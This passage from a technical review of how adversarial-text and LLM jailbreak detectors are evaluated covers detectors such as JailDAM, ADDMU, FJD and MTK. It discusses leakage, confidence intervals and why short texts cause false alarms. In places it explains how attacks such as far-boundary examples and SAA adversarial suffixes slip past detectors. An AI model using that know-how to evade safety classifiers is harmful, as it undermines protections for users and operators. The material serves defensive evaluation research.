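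Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%, which suggests that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. But a language model also wrote the Alpaca instructions in the harmless training data, so the paraphrases may have resembled that data in other ways too.

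The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a Python process".

A detector that learns only from harmless examples can have a similar problem. JailDAM, which protects models that accept both images and text, flags inputs that differ from the harmless ones it learned from. In its original test, all the harmless examples came from one dataset, MM-Vet-v2, and the attacks came from others, so recognising MM-Vet-v2 was enough to score well.

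*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that adding harmless examples from new sources, including questions about medical images, lowered JailDAM's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.706 and its precision from 0.949 to 0.569. Recall fell only from 0.976 to 0.945, so the main problem was false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless input.

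### Copies of the same text

Training and test data can also share individual texts. If a tester shuffles the 2,500 texts from 1,250 pairs of film reviews and sets aside 500 for testing, about 400 of those will have the other text from their pair in the training data.

Whether overlap between training and test data raises or lowers a detector's score depends on the labels. If an original is in the training data and its adversarial copy is in the test, a detector that memorised the original might mistake the copy for it and let it pass, which would lower the score. Overlap between texts with the same label is more likely to raise the score, and can easily occur in a test that changes only the attack. If PWWS and TextFooler attack the same reviews, the same originals can serve as harmless examples in both training and test. A detector that had memorised them would raise few false alarms in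 the test but might raise many on new reviews.

The remedy is to split the original reviews into training and test sets before running any attack, for example 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. Every text made from a review then stays in the same set as that review, whichever attack produced it. The same split has to apply to every attack and target model in the comparison.

The effect of a leak also depends on the detector. WDR's 29 small decision trees can hardly memorise thousands of reviews. GPS's neural network has more capacity, although it receives only two numbers per word. Tuck and Verma report how many texts are in each part of their data, but not whether they kept each original in the same part as its altered copy.

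*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of detectors for text classifiers, also avoided pairing attacked texts with their originals within the test set. The researchers attacked one group of texts and took the harmless examples from another, which makes the test texts more independent of each other.

Duplicates across datasets are harder to notice. An audit of Fomin's collection found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. If a prompt appears in two datasets and the tester leaves out one, the other copy remains in the training data, although Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leakage. The measured false-positive rates on these datasets may therefore be too low. To prevent this, a tester has to search the whole collection for duplicates and keep all copies of a text on the same side of the split.

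### Attacks that stop as soon as they succeed

Most word-substitution attacks stop once the target model's prediction changes, so their texts lie close to the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class has only a small lead over the next most likely one. PWWS, TextFooler and BAE choose replacement words differently but usually share this stopping rule. A detector that only looks for a small lead can therefore transfer from one of these attacks to another.

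Yin and colleagues tested a detector of almost exactly this kind, which flags a text if the target model gives the predicted class a low probability. With BERT as the target model and TextFooler as the attack, its AUROC was 88.0% on SST-2, 97.5% on AG News and 90.6% on Yelp. RDE, the density-based detector of Yoo and colleagues, scored slightly lower on all three, with 86.5%, 97.0% and 89.6%.

Yin and colleagues then changed the stopping rule so that the attack continued until the target model gave a wrong class a probability of at least 0.9. They chose this value so that the model would be about as confident on adversarial texts as on ordinary ones, and they call the resulting texts far-boundary examples. The table gives adversarial recall in percent for TextFooler against BERT, with each detector set to flag no more than 10% of ordinary texts. In each cell, the first figure is for the usual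 stopping rule and the second is for far-boundary examples.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 64.0 → 31.2 | 95.2 → 82.0 | 73.9 → 66.0 |
| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 72.0 → 31.5 |
| FGWS | 62.9 → 61.8 | 83.0 → 84.8 | 67.1 → 72.2 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 45.7 → 49.9 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 99.2 → 97.5 | 78.7 → 72.8 |

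RDE lost about half of its recall on SST-2 and more than half on Yelp. FGWS and perplexity mostly improved, perhaps because the longer search replaced more words and left more traces in the text. The far-boundary examples preserved the original meaning about as well as the usual ones. On SST-2, people rated meaning preservation across three attacks at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for the usual stopping rule.

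RDE did better than random guessing on far-boundary examples from SST-2. With false positives limited to 10%, it caught 31.9% of the attacks, while a random detector would catch only 10%. RDE's F1 was 45.0%, compared with about 17% for that random detector, and its AUROC was 81.5%. Yin and colleagues describe existing detectors as worse than random guessing on these examples, which is misleading because they compare RDE's F1 with 50%, the F1 of a detector that flags half of all texts at random.

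ADDMU, their own detector, measures how stable the target model's prediction is under two kinds of disturbance. For model uncertainty, it runs the target model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the class probabilities vary. For data uncertainty, it masks random words in up to 100 copies of the text and computes

DU(*x*) = average over the copies *x*ᵢ of 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ),

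where *y* is the class predicted for the full text and *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is its probability for the masked copy. ADDMU then calculates what share of ordinary texts has a value at least as high, does the same for model uncertainty, and multiplies the two shares. A small product suggests an attack.

This works because a model can be confident about a text and still change its prediction when a few words are missing. ADDMU had the highest recall on all three datasets in the table under both stopping rules. But on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, the new rule lowered its recall against TextFooler from 68.9% to 53.6%. Yin and colleagues tuned ADDMU on attacked validation texts, so its results are not a pure test on unknown attacks.

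### Failed attacks and changed meanings

Training and test sets usually leave out failed attacks, as Tuck and Verma's do, but a detector in use would receive them too. High recall on successful attacks doesn't show whether a detector will flag failed ones. A detector that looks for rare words might flag them, while one that looks for unstable predictions might not. Flagging them is unnecessary if the goal is only to prevent wrong labels, but useful for identifying attackers. Testers can report separately what share of failed attacks the detector flags.

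Some successful attacks may have changed the meaning of the text. In one example from Yin and colleagues, BAE replaced "bright sheen" with "bad sheen" in a film review, and the target model then correctly classified the altered review as negative. The text is still labeled adversarial in the test set, so the detector is marked wrong if it lets the text through.

Yin and colleagues had people relabel the sentiment of altered reviews. The table shows how often these people judged that the sentiment had changed, separately for texts that ADDMU detected and texts it missed. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates what recall would be without the texts whose sentiment had changed, assuming the relabelled reviews were representative. All figures are percentages.

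| Dataset and attack | Changed, among detected texts | Changed, among missed texts | Recall on all texts | Estimated recall without changed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9 | 36.0 | 67.1 | 74 |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6 | 59.7 | 45.9 | 65 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1 | 41.1 | 78.7 | 83 |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 78 |

On SST-2, the difference in recall between TextFooler and BAE shrinks from 21 points to about 9. More than half of ADDMU's apparent difficulty with BAE on this dataset may therefore come from texts that should not have been in the test. About 39% of all the BAE examples on SST-2 had changed sentiment. Yin and colleagues write that more than half had, but this is true only of the examples ADDMU missed. Some of the judgements that sentiment had changed may reflect ordinary disagreement about a review's sentiment, which relabelling the unaltered reviews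 would have measured.

Automatic similarity checks let such texts through, so it is worth having people read a sample from every attack before comparing scores.

Even a carefully checked test set is fixed in advance, so it cannot represent attackers who adapt to the detector. Wang, Xiong and He (2021) evaluate that case separately in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*.

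## How many data splits are needed, and what does a confidence interval cover?

On short film reviews attacked with IGA, the WDR detector trained on IMDb has an F1 of 70.4, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 5.5 over 30 data splits. A confidence interval covers only the variation from whatever changed between the repetitions used to compute it. Someone repeating this test could train the detector on other reviews, score it on other reviews, or run the attack again. Each would move the score by a different amount, so the interval does not give the range to expect from every kind of repeat.

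### Sources of variation

| Source | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The texts the detector learns from | Train on several samples and score every detector on the same test texts |
| Test sample | The texts that produce the score | Compute a binomial or bootstrap interval, or collect new test texts |
| Random seed | Chance steps in training, such as a neural network's starting weights | Retrain on the same texts with other seeds |
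| Attack run | The adversarial texts that a randomised attack finds for the same originals | Run the attack again |
| Reference data | The stored examples with which some detectors compare each new text | Redraw the examples and keep everything else fixed |

Random data splits usually change the training and test samples together, so the spread of the scores combines variation from both. The spread doesn't include variation between attack runs, because every split contains stored texts from the same run. This matters most for attacks with random steps, such as the genetic algorithm IGA.

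Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources separately. They used five tasks, including sentiment classification with BERT, and trained each model 200 times per source while holding the other sources fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or automatically searching for good training settings, such as the learning rate.

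Deep-learning papers often repeat an experiment with a few seeds on one fixed split, which measures one of the smaller sources of variation. None of the study's five tasks involved adversarial text, so it doesn't estimate the variation from attack runs or reference data.

The sources of variation that matter also depend on the question. A firm that buys a finished detector will never retrain it, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that the test data is then the only source left. Someone who asks whether WDR is a better method than FGWS also needs to account for variation in the training sample.

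### The error from a finite test set

If a detector catches a share *p* of *n* adversarial texts, and its errors are independent, the usual 95% interval for its recall is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

FGWS caught 174 of the 250 PWWS texts aimed at the LSTM on IMDb, a recall of 69.6%. The binomial formula gives a margin of ± 5.7 points, so another 250 texts from the same source could easily have given a recall of 65% or 74%. Bouthillier and colleagues checked the binomial model on three classification tasks and found that it was a reasonably good match for the variation from resampling the data.

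The formula fails for recall near 0 or 100%. If a detector catches all 250 texts, it gives an interval of ± 0. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

It runs from 98.5% to 100% for 250 out of 250, and from 63.6% to 75.0% for 174 out of 250.

F1 and AUROC have no formula as simple as this, so testers often use the bootstrap. They draw *n* texts from the test set with replacement, so that some texts appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the score. After, say, 2,000 repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the scores. If the test set consists of originals and their altered copies, the tester should draw whole pairs, because a detector's errors on the two texts may be related.

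Any such relation between errors reduces the information in a test set. If *m* adversarial texts come from each original and the detector's errors on them have a correlation of *r*, then *n* texts give only about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If FGWS's 250 texts had come from 50 reviews, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 83 independent texts, and the interval would widen from ± 5.7 to ± 9.9 points.

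Only a larger test set reduces this sampling error. Measuring a recall of 90% to within three percentage points takes about 380 independent adversarial texts, and measuring it to within one point takes about 3,500.

### Why more splits stop helping

The textbook interval for the mean score over *k* splits is the mean ± *t* × *S*/√*k*, where *S* is the standard deviation of the scores and *t* is a factor that depends on *k* (2.05 for 30 splits). Under this formula, adding enough splits would make the interval as narrow as desired.

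But the formula assumes that the splits are independent, and random splits of one dataset are not. If every split uses 80% of the texts for training, two training sets share 80% of their texts on average. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of a mean over correlated repetitions as

Var(mean) = *σ*²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *ρσ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of a single score and *ρ* the average correlation between two scores. Adding splits shrinks the first term towards zero, while the second approaches *ρσ*² and stays there.

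The correlation is hard to estimate from the splits themselves. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a widely used approximation around 2000, which sets *ρ* to the share of the data used for testing. The corrected interval is then

mean ± *t* × *S* × √(1/*k* + *n*_test/*n*_train).

With 30 splits at 80/20, the term under the square root grows from 1/30 to 1/30 + 1/4, which makes the interval 2.9 times wider. The table shows both intervals for scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

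| Number of splits | Textbook interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 1.6 | ± 2.4 |
| 10 | ± 0.9 | ± 1.7 |
| 30 | ± 0.5 | ± 1.4 |
| 100 | ± 0.3 | ± 1.3 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.1 | ± 1.3 |

Increasing the number of data splits from 5 to 30 is worthwhile, but increasing it further to 1,000 gains almost nothing. Beyond 30 splits, a narrower confidence interval requires more data.

Varying more sources of randomness at once also helps, because it lowers the correlation between repetitions. Bouthillier and colleagues compared up to 100 repetitions that reused the same training settings with repetitions that each included a new search for settings. When only the starting weights varied, 100 fixed-settings repetitions were, at best, as informative as about two with searches. When the data, the weights and the other random steps all varied, they were as informative as between 2 and 100, depending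 on the task. The 100 fixed-settings repetitions took 21 hours, and the 100 with searches took 1,070.

The correction by Nadeau and Bengio suits a test in the training configuration, where the training and test texts come from the same pool. In a transfer test, the test texts come from another configuration and often stay the same for every split. The splits then measure only the effect of the training sample, and the error from the test set has to be added:

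Var(mean) ≈ *S*²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

If a score of 84% on 500 test texts is treated as an accuracy, the second term alone is ± 3.2 points. Using more training samples does not reduce it.

### Repeated parts of one test set

Some papers repeat a test on random parts of a single test set. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* with a detector called FJD. FJD puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt and flags the prompt if the language model's confidence in the first token of its reply is low. They report AUROC with a ± figure based on five repetitions, each on a random 80% of the test data.

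These repetitions mostly reuse the same prompts, so they differ less than five new test sets would. For an average such as recall, let *s* be the standard deviation of the individual results. The standard error for the full test set is *s*/√*n*. A random part of size *m*, drawn without replacement, deviates from the full-set result by a typical amount of

*s* × √((1/*m*)(1 − *m*/*n*)),

which for *m* = 0.8*n* is exactly half of *s*/√*n*. The same holds approximately for AUROC. If a paper then divides by √5 to get a standard error for the mean, the result is less than a quarter of the true one.

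The published ± values also vary more than this procedure alone can explain. Against the jailbreak attack AutoDAN, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.7964 ± 0.0004 with Guanaco-7B as the target model, and FJD had 0.7964 ± 0.0182 with Vicuna-7B. Sampling error depends mainly on the AUROC and the number of prompts, so two equal AUROCs should have similar errors unless the numbers of prompts differed enormously.

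The attacks use harmful requests from AdvBench, which has 520. With 520 attacks and as many harmless prompts, a common approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 at roughly 0.014, while estimating it from random 80% subsets would give about 0.007. On Vicuna-7B, FJD's lead over GradSafe, a detector that uses the model's gradients, was also 0.007, so it could easily disappear with other prompts. FJD's larger leads, such as 0.96 against 0.82 for the best of the three competing detectors on Llama2-7B, are much less likely to disappear.

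### What the 30 splits of WDR cover

Mosca and colleagues drew the 30 splits from the training configuration. They give no interval for FGWS, because it is deterministic and "different data-splits lead to the same performance".

A deterministic detector such as FGWS always gives the same answer for the same text, so its score is sure to stay the same across splits only if the test texts do. If the 500 test texts were fixed, the intervals for WDR cover variation from the training sample but not from the test sample. If they were not fixed, FGWS should also have had an interval. Either way, the recall of 69.6% on the LSTM has a sampling error of about ±5.7 points, which the table does not show.

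WDR's F1 in its training configuration on IMDb is 92.1 ± 0.5, whereas the binomial formula gives about ± 2.4 for a score of that size on 500 texts.

It is also unclear what the ± figures measure. In the result of 70.4 ± 5.5 on Rotten Tomatoes with IGA, 5.5 could be the half-width of an interval for the mean, which would make the standard deviation between splits about 15 points (5.5 × √30/2.05). It could instead describe the range of individual splits, which would make the standard deviation only about 3 points (5.5/1.96).

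The recall figures make the first reading look unlikely. On the LSTM, the same detector has a recall of 86.8 ± 8.5, which under that reading would imply a standard deviation of about 23 points. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a spread that wide would require very low recall in a few splits, for example about 24% in three or four of the 30 and 95% in the rest. That would be odd for a detector trained on 3,000 texts.

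But the second reading doesn't fit the training configuration well. An interval of ± 0.5 would then mean a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, or roughly one text in 500. Retraining on different texts seems unlikely to change the results so little unless the training samples were nearly identical. If ± 0.5 is instead an interval for the mean, it implies a standard deviation of 1.3 points, close to the 1.2 expected from changing the 500 test texts alone. Neither reading fits all the published figures, so a table should include a note on which kind of interval it uses and what changed between splits.

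### Comparing two detectors on the same texts

Two detectors can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably. If they score the same texts, the texts that are hard for both lower both scores without affecting the difference between them. A paired test uses only the texts on which the detectors disagree.

McNemar's test is the best-known paired test for right-or-wrong answers. Let *a* be the number of texts that only detector A classifies correctly, and *b* the number that only B does. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a division at least as uneven as *a* to *b*.

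Suppose detector A classifies 12 more of 500 texts correctly than detector B, a lead of 2.4 points. If they disagree on 20 texts, with A right on 16 and B on 4, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.012 if the detectors were equally accurate. If they disagree on 40 texts, with A right on 26 and B on 14, the probability is 0.08. The same lead is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only in the first case.

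Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, applied McNemar's test to part-of-speech taggers. On the standard split of newspaper text, the Stanford tagger labelled 97.35% of words correctly (Wilson interval 97.26–97.44%) and LAPOS labelled 97.22% correctly (97.13–97.31%). The intervals overlap, but the difference was significant in the paired test.

Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, and the Stanford tagger was significantly better in only one. On a version of the text with corrected labels, it was significantly better in none and did worse in 14. They conclude that some published improvements fit the standard test set and do not generalise.

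They had also made each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. If two detectors are equal in all 28 comparisons, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, we should expect 1.4 false positives on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 76%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which for 28 comparisons gives a level of about 0.18% and makes the intervals about 1.6 times wider. The correction remains valid when the comparisons are related, though it may then be stricter than necessary.

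Counting only the splits with a significant difference can miss a small but consistent lead. On the original labels, the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS in only two of the 20 splits, but just one split gave a significant result. Bouthillier and colleagues propose counting wins directly. They compute the share of splits in which A beats B, with a bootstrap interval, and call A better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The Stanford tagger won up to 18 of the 20 splits, so it would probably count as better under this rule.

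In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and falsely detected an improvement in about 10% of cases where the methods did not differ. Comparing averages over 50 splits, with a threshold based on the typical size of published improvements, missed about 90% of real improvements. The rule based on wins missed about 30% and had a false positive rate of about 5%.

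### Recounting the 28 comparisons of WDR and FGWS

Mosca and colleagues count 22 wins and 5 losses for WDR from the averages alone. The table gives a recount that treats a comparison as undecided if the FGWS score lies inside WDR's interval, along with three variations. None of these four counts appears in the paper.

| Interval used | WDR better | Undecided | WDR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 21 | 3 | 4 |
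| With a Bonferroni correction for 28 comparisons | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| As reported, with FGWS converted to an average over both classes | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| As reported, plus test-set error for both detectors | about 16 | about 11 | 1 |

In the first row, the undecided comparisons are the CNN on IMDb, the CNN on AG News, and the IMDb-trained detector on Rotten Tomatoes with IGA. The four losses are both PWWS tests on Rotten Tomatoes and both PWWS tests on Yelp.

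The Bonferroni correction changes little, because most of WDR's leads are much larger than its intervals. Test-set error matters more. Accounting for it makes WDR's 2.6-point lead in the IMDb training configuration inconclusive, for example, and leaves WDR with only one clear loss, for the AG News detector on Yelp with PWWS.

The last row is deliberately cautious. It treats F1 as an accuracy and the two detectors' errors as independent, although both detectors probably scored the same texts. A paired test would narrow the intervals somewhat, but it needs the individual predictions. WDR's large leads on BAE remain in every row, so the doubt is mainly about the PWWS comparisons.

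### Fifty seeds and a redrawn reference bank

When a detector compares new texts with stored examples, those examples are a source of variation that data splits and test-set intervals normally leave out. Tehabsim and colleagues studied this variation with MTK, a jailbreak detector whose reference bank holds 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.

At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks the stored prompts by how close their internal representations are to that of the new prompt. It then computes

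*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) × Σ *m*ⱼ,

where *m*ⱼ is the number of malicious prompts that rank ahead of the *j*-th nearest harmless one, and the sum runs over the *k* nearest harmless prompts. The result is the average rank of those *k* prompts. If *k* is 3 and the nearest stored prompts are, in order, harmless, malicious, malicious, harmless and harmless, the harmless ones have ranks 1, 4 and 5, and *r* is 3.33. An isolation forest, a program that looks for unusual patterns, then scores the sequence of *r* values across the layers.

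The released version of MTK has one random seed for each of four language models. The seed determines the reference bank, the sample of attack prompts and the random steps of the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds. The released seed ranked first by average AUROC for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second for Llama-2.

If someone had picked the four seeds blindly, the chance of each ranking in the top two of 50 would be about 1 in 400,000. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but a score from the best of many seeds overstates what a user should expect from a new seed. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 50 is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

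Average AUROC varied fairly little between seeds, but detection of individual attacks could vary widely. One family of attacks, SAA, adds an adversarial suffix to a jailbreak template. With the released seed for Mistral and a threshold set for about 5% false positives, MTK caught all 500 SAA prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 99.2% to 100%. But across the 50 seeds, recall ranged from 0 to 100%, with a median of 30.3%.

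Tehabsim and colleagues then kept the attack prompts and the isolation forest fixed and redrew only the reference bank. Recall on Mistral again ranged from 0 to 100%. The Wilson interval is a reasonable estimate for more SAA prompts with the same bank, but it does not apply to a different bank. Similarly, the paper's bootstrap intervals do not cover new kinds of jailbreak because they resample only the observed attack families.

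The count of 500 SAA prompts is somewhat misleading because they share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so their errors may be strongly correlated. To check this, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 prompts with different requests. With the released seeds, recall fell from 100% to 99.9% on Mistral and from 11.4% to 11.2% on Llama-2. The shared request therefore made little difference here, although the new prompts still use the same template and suffixes.

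Redrawing the bank shows that its contents matter, but not which examples make the difference. To find out, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this raised average SAA recall over three banks from 0.2% to 100%, whereas replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts left it at 0.2%. The SAA-like prompts also lowered average recall on the other eleven attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%.

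On Mistral, the same replacement did not help. SAA recall was 32.4%, compared with 35.7% after the ordinary replacement, but this difference means little because there were only three banks and results varied widely between them. Recall on the other families was 9.5%, compared with 41.7% after the ordinary replacement.

Redrawing the bank also revealed a flaw in the source data that would not have shown up with a single bank. Three malformed entries in the pool of malicious prompts often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. The AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the bank contained more of these entries, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws.

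Tehabsim and colleagues found that differences between banks of reference data did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts. They recommend testing detectors of this type with several reference draws.

### Random splits and new data

Gorman and Bedrick recommend random splits to guard against methods that overfit one standard test set. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits also give overly optimistic results. The training and test sets come from the same collection, so they resemble each other more than either resembles the texts a system will process later.

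They tested this on seven language tasks, using new samples that a user would expect the system to handle, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year. Performance was worse on the new samples than on random splits in all seven. In one task, a classifier had to tell whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new samples.

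Two systems can also rank differently on random splits and on new samples. Removing one component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits, but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new samples. Using more random splits would have made the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the original approach with a Bayesian model that combines cross-validation results from several datasets. It estimates the probability that one system will outperform another or that the two will be practically equal. Søgaard and colleagues respond that these estimates still assume the datasets are representative, an assumption their own results put in doubt.

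They prefer several independently collected test sets. For adversarial text, this means new source texts and a new attack run, ideally from more than one dataset. If that is too expensive, they recommend making the test part deliberately different from the training part. Splits that maximised a measure of distance between the two parts predicted performance on new samples better than random splits did, with a mean squared error of 0.011 instead of 0.030. Training on shorter sentences and testing only on the longest ones still gave more optimistic results than the new samples in five of the seven tasks.

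## Why do short and long texts give different detection results?

In the WDR tests, F1 dropped most on the shortest texts, the single sentences of Rotten Tomatoes. It fell to 74.1% for the detector trained on long film reviews and to 75.8% for the one trained on news. Mosca and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts. WDR looks for words that the prediction depends on, and in a short text, ordinary words may matter as much as those the attack replaced.

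Suppose a long review contains eight words of praise, each adding about 1 to the margin by which "positive" leads. Removing one leaves a margin of about 7. In the sentence "The acting is superb", nearly all of the margin comes from "superb", so removing that word drops the margin to around zero and may turn it negative. The same happens when WDR removes a word that an attack has planted.

### False alarms on Rotten Tomatoes

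If this explanation is right, the detector should mainly raise more false alarms, and the published scores allow a rough check. On a balanced test set with adversarial recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

macro-averaged F1 = *r*/(1 + *r* + *f*) + (1 − *f*)/(3 − *r* − *f*).

The detector trained on IMDb had a recall of 85.1% and an F1 of 74.1% on Rotten Tomatoes. Together, these give a false-positive rate of about 36%, one point below the quicker estimate used earlier. The table includes rates calculated the same way for the other tests. The paper doesn't report any of these false-positive rates.

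| Test | Trained on IMDb: recall | False-positive rate | Trained on AG News: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training configuration | 94.2% | 10% | 94.8% | 8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 85.1% | 36% | 78.5% | 27% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, IGA | 90.2% | 47% | 85.4% | 37% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 82.2% | 44% | 75.2% | 33% |

These rates are approximate because they come from averages over 30 data splits. Using either end of the published F1 interval would change the 36% to 30% or 42%.

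With PWWS, about three quarters of the errors that the IMDb-trained detector added on Rotten Tomatoes are false alarms, which fits the explanation well. Mosca and colleagues add that recall remains high because removing a replaced word still restores the original prediction. This is less true of the detector trained on AG News, for which missed attacks make up nearly half of the added errors.

### Length, task and style

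News items are also short, yet the detector trained on IMDb worked well on them. In the table, the median length for IMDb comes from Yoo and colleagues, and the mean lengths for the other two datasets come from Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information*.

| Dataset | Task | Typical length in words | F1 of WDR trained on IMDb | Estimated false-positive rate |
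|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment | 161 | 92.1% | 10% |
| AG News | Topic | 44 | 93.1% | 10% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment | 20 | 74.1% | 36% |

Detection was no worse at 44 words than at 161, but there were more than three times as many false alarms at 20 words as at 44. Length may only matter below some point between 20 and 44 words, though AG News and Rotten Tomatoes also differ in task and style, which could explain the increase.

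A short text does not necessarily depend on any single word. A news item about a takeover might contain "shares", "bid", "profit" and "company", any one of which would identify it as business news, whereas the sentiment of a single sentence often depends on one or two words. Tuck and Verma found a related difference with GPS, their detector based on masking important words. Its importance ranking found the altered words more easily in AG News than in the sentiment datasets, which they attribute to the news items' clear topics.

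Rotten Tomatoes may also be harder for the target model. The BiLSTM that Chen and colleagues trained labelled 93.2% of AG News items correctly but only 73.5% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences. It reached 87.2% on SST-2, although those film-review sentences are just as short. Mosca and colleagues used DistilBERT, a stronger model, but its predictions may also be less confident on Rotten Tomatoes than on the other datasets. Less confident predictions have smaller margins, which can cause false alarms at any text length.

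The WDR tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because they include no 20-word news items or 44-word film reviews. They do show that short length alone doesn't make the detector fail.

### How length affects each kind of detector

WDR takes a list of fixed length, so a 20-word sentence produces 20 scores followed by zeros as padding. A score of zero means that removing a word leaves the predicted class tied with the next most likely class, which is more typical of a replaced word than of an ordinary one. A decision tree that flags low scores far down the list could therefore flag a text because it is short.

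However, this is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. A typical news item also has zeros from about position 45 onwards, and these didn't increase false alarms for the detector trained on long reviews. The first three positions in the list influence the detector most, and even a short sentence fills those with real scores.

FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones, made the opposite error on Rotten Tomatoes and missed more adversarial texts. Its recall fell from 82.7% on IMDb to 67.8%, while its estimated false-positive rate rose only from 2% to 4%. This estimate assumes that the published F1 covers the adversarial class alone. Recall may have fallen because an attack on a short text can succeed with fewer replacements, which gives FGWS fewer chances to detect it. For example, if FGWS has an independent 70% chance of recognising each replaced word, it has a 70% chance of detecting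 a text with one replacement and a 97% chance of recognising at least one of three.

For detectors that average over words, such as perplexity, the effect of length depends on how many words the attack replaces. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the improbability of individual words, measured on a log scale. If an attack replaces *m* of *n* words and makes each more improbable by Δ, it shifts the average by *m*Δ/*n*. The average of an ordinary text varies by about *σ*/√*n*, so the strength of the signal relative to this noise is

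(*m*Δ/*n*) / (*σ*/√*n*) = *m*Δ/(*σ*√*n*).

A single replacement is therefore easier to detect in a short text. If the attack instead replaces a fixed share of the words, *m* grows in proportion to *n* and the signal is stronger in a long text. √*n* is about 3.2 times larger for a 160-word text than for a 16-word text, so four replacements in the longer text are easier to detect than one in the shorter text.

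The formula assumes that ordinary texts differ only by chance in their choice of words. They also differ in style and subject, and this variation does not shrink as texts get longer. In tests by Yin and colleagues, perplexity caught more of TextFooler's attacks on the medium-length texts of AG News than on the shorter texts of SST-2 or the longer ones of Yelp, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

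GPS always masks 20 words, which is about one word in eight in a typical IMDb review and nearly half of an AG News item. In a 16-word sentence it masks every word, so the importance ranking excludes nothing. The choice of 20 seems to matter little for the datasets that Tuck and Verma tested, where masking only five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

The scale of the sensitivity scores may be a bigger problem. GPS measures how far the average of a text's word vectors turns when one word is masked. If masking changed only that word's vector, the average would move by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, and for small changes the cosine distance would be proportional to 1/*n*². The same change would then produce a score about 13 times higher in a 44-word text than in a 161-word text. The actual difference is probably smaller because masking a word also changes the vectors of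 its neighbours. But an attack only doubles the average score, from 0.014 to 0.028, so even a much weaker effect of length could make ordinary short texts look adversarial to a detector trained on long ones.

The published transfer tests between datasets would not reveal this problem, because Tuck and Verma transferred GPS only between Yelp and IMDb, whose reviews are about equally long.

In long texts, a method can also detect attacks accurately without being as good at finding the altered words. On AG News, methods that ranked the altered words higher also tended to detect attacks more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On IMDb, the correlation was only 0.25 and not statistically significant. GPS ranked the altered words less well on IMDb than on AG News, but its average detection accuracy was slightly higher (88.4% versus 87.5%). Tuck and Verma suggest that text length or more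 complex meaning may explain the weak correlation on IMDb.

### A separate threshold for short texts

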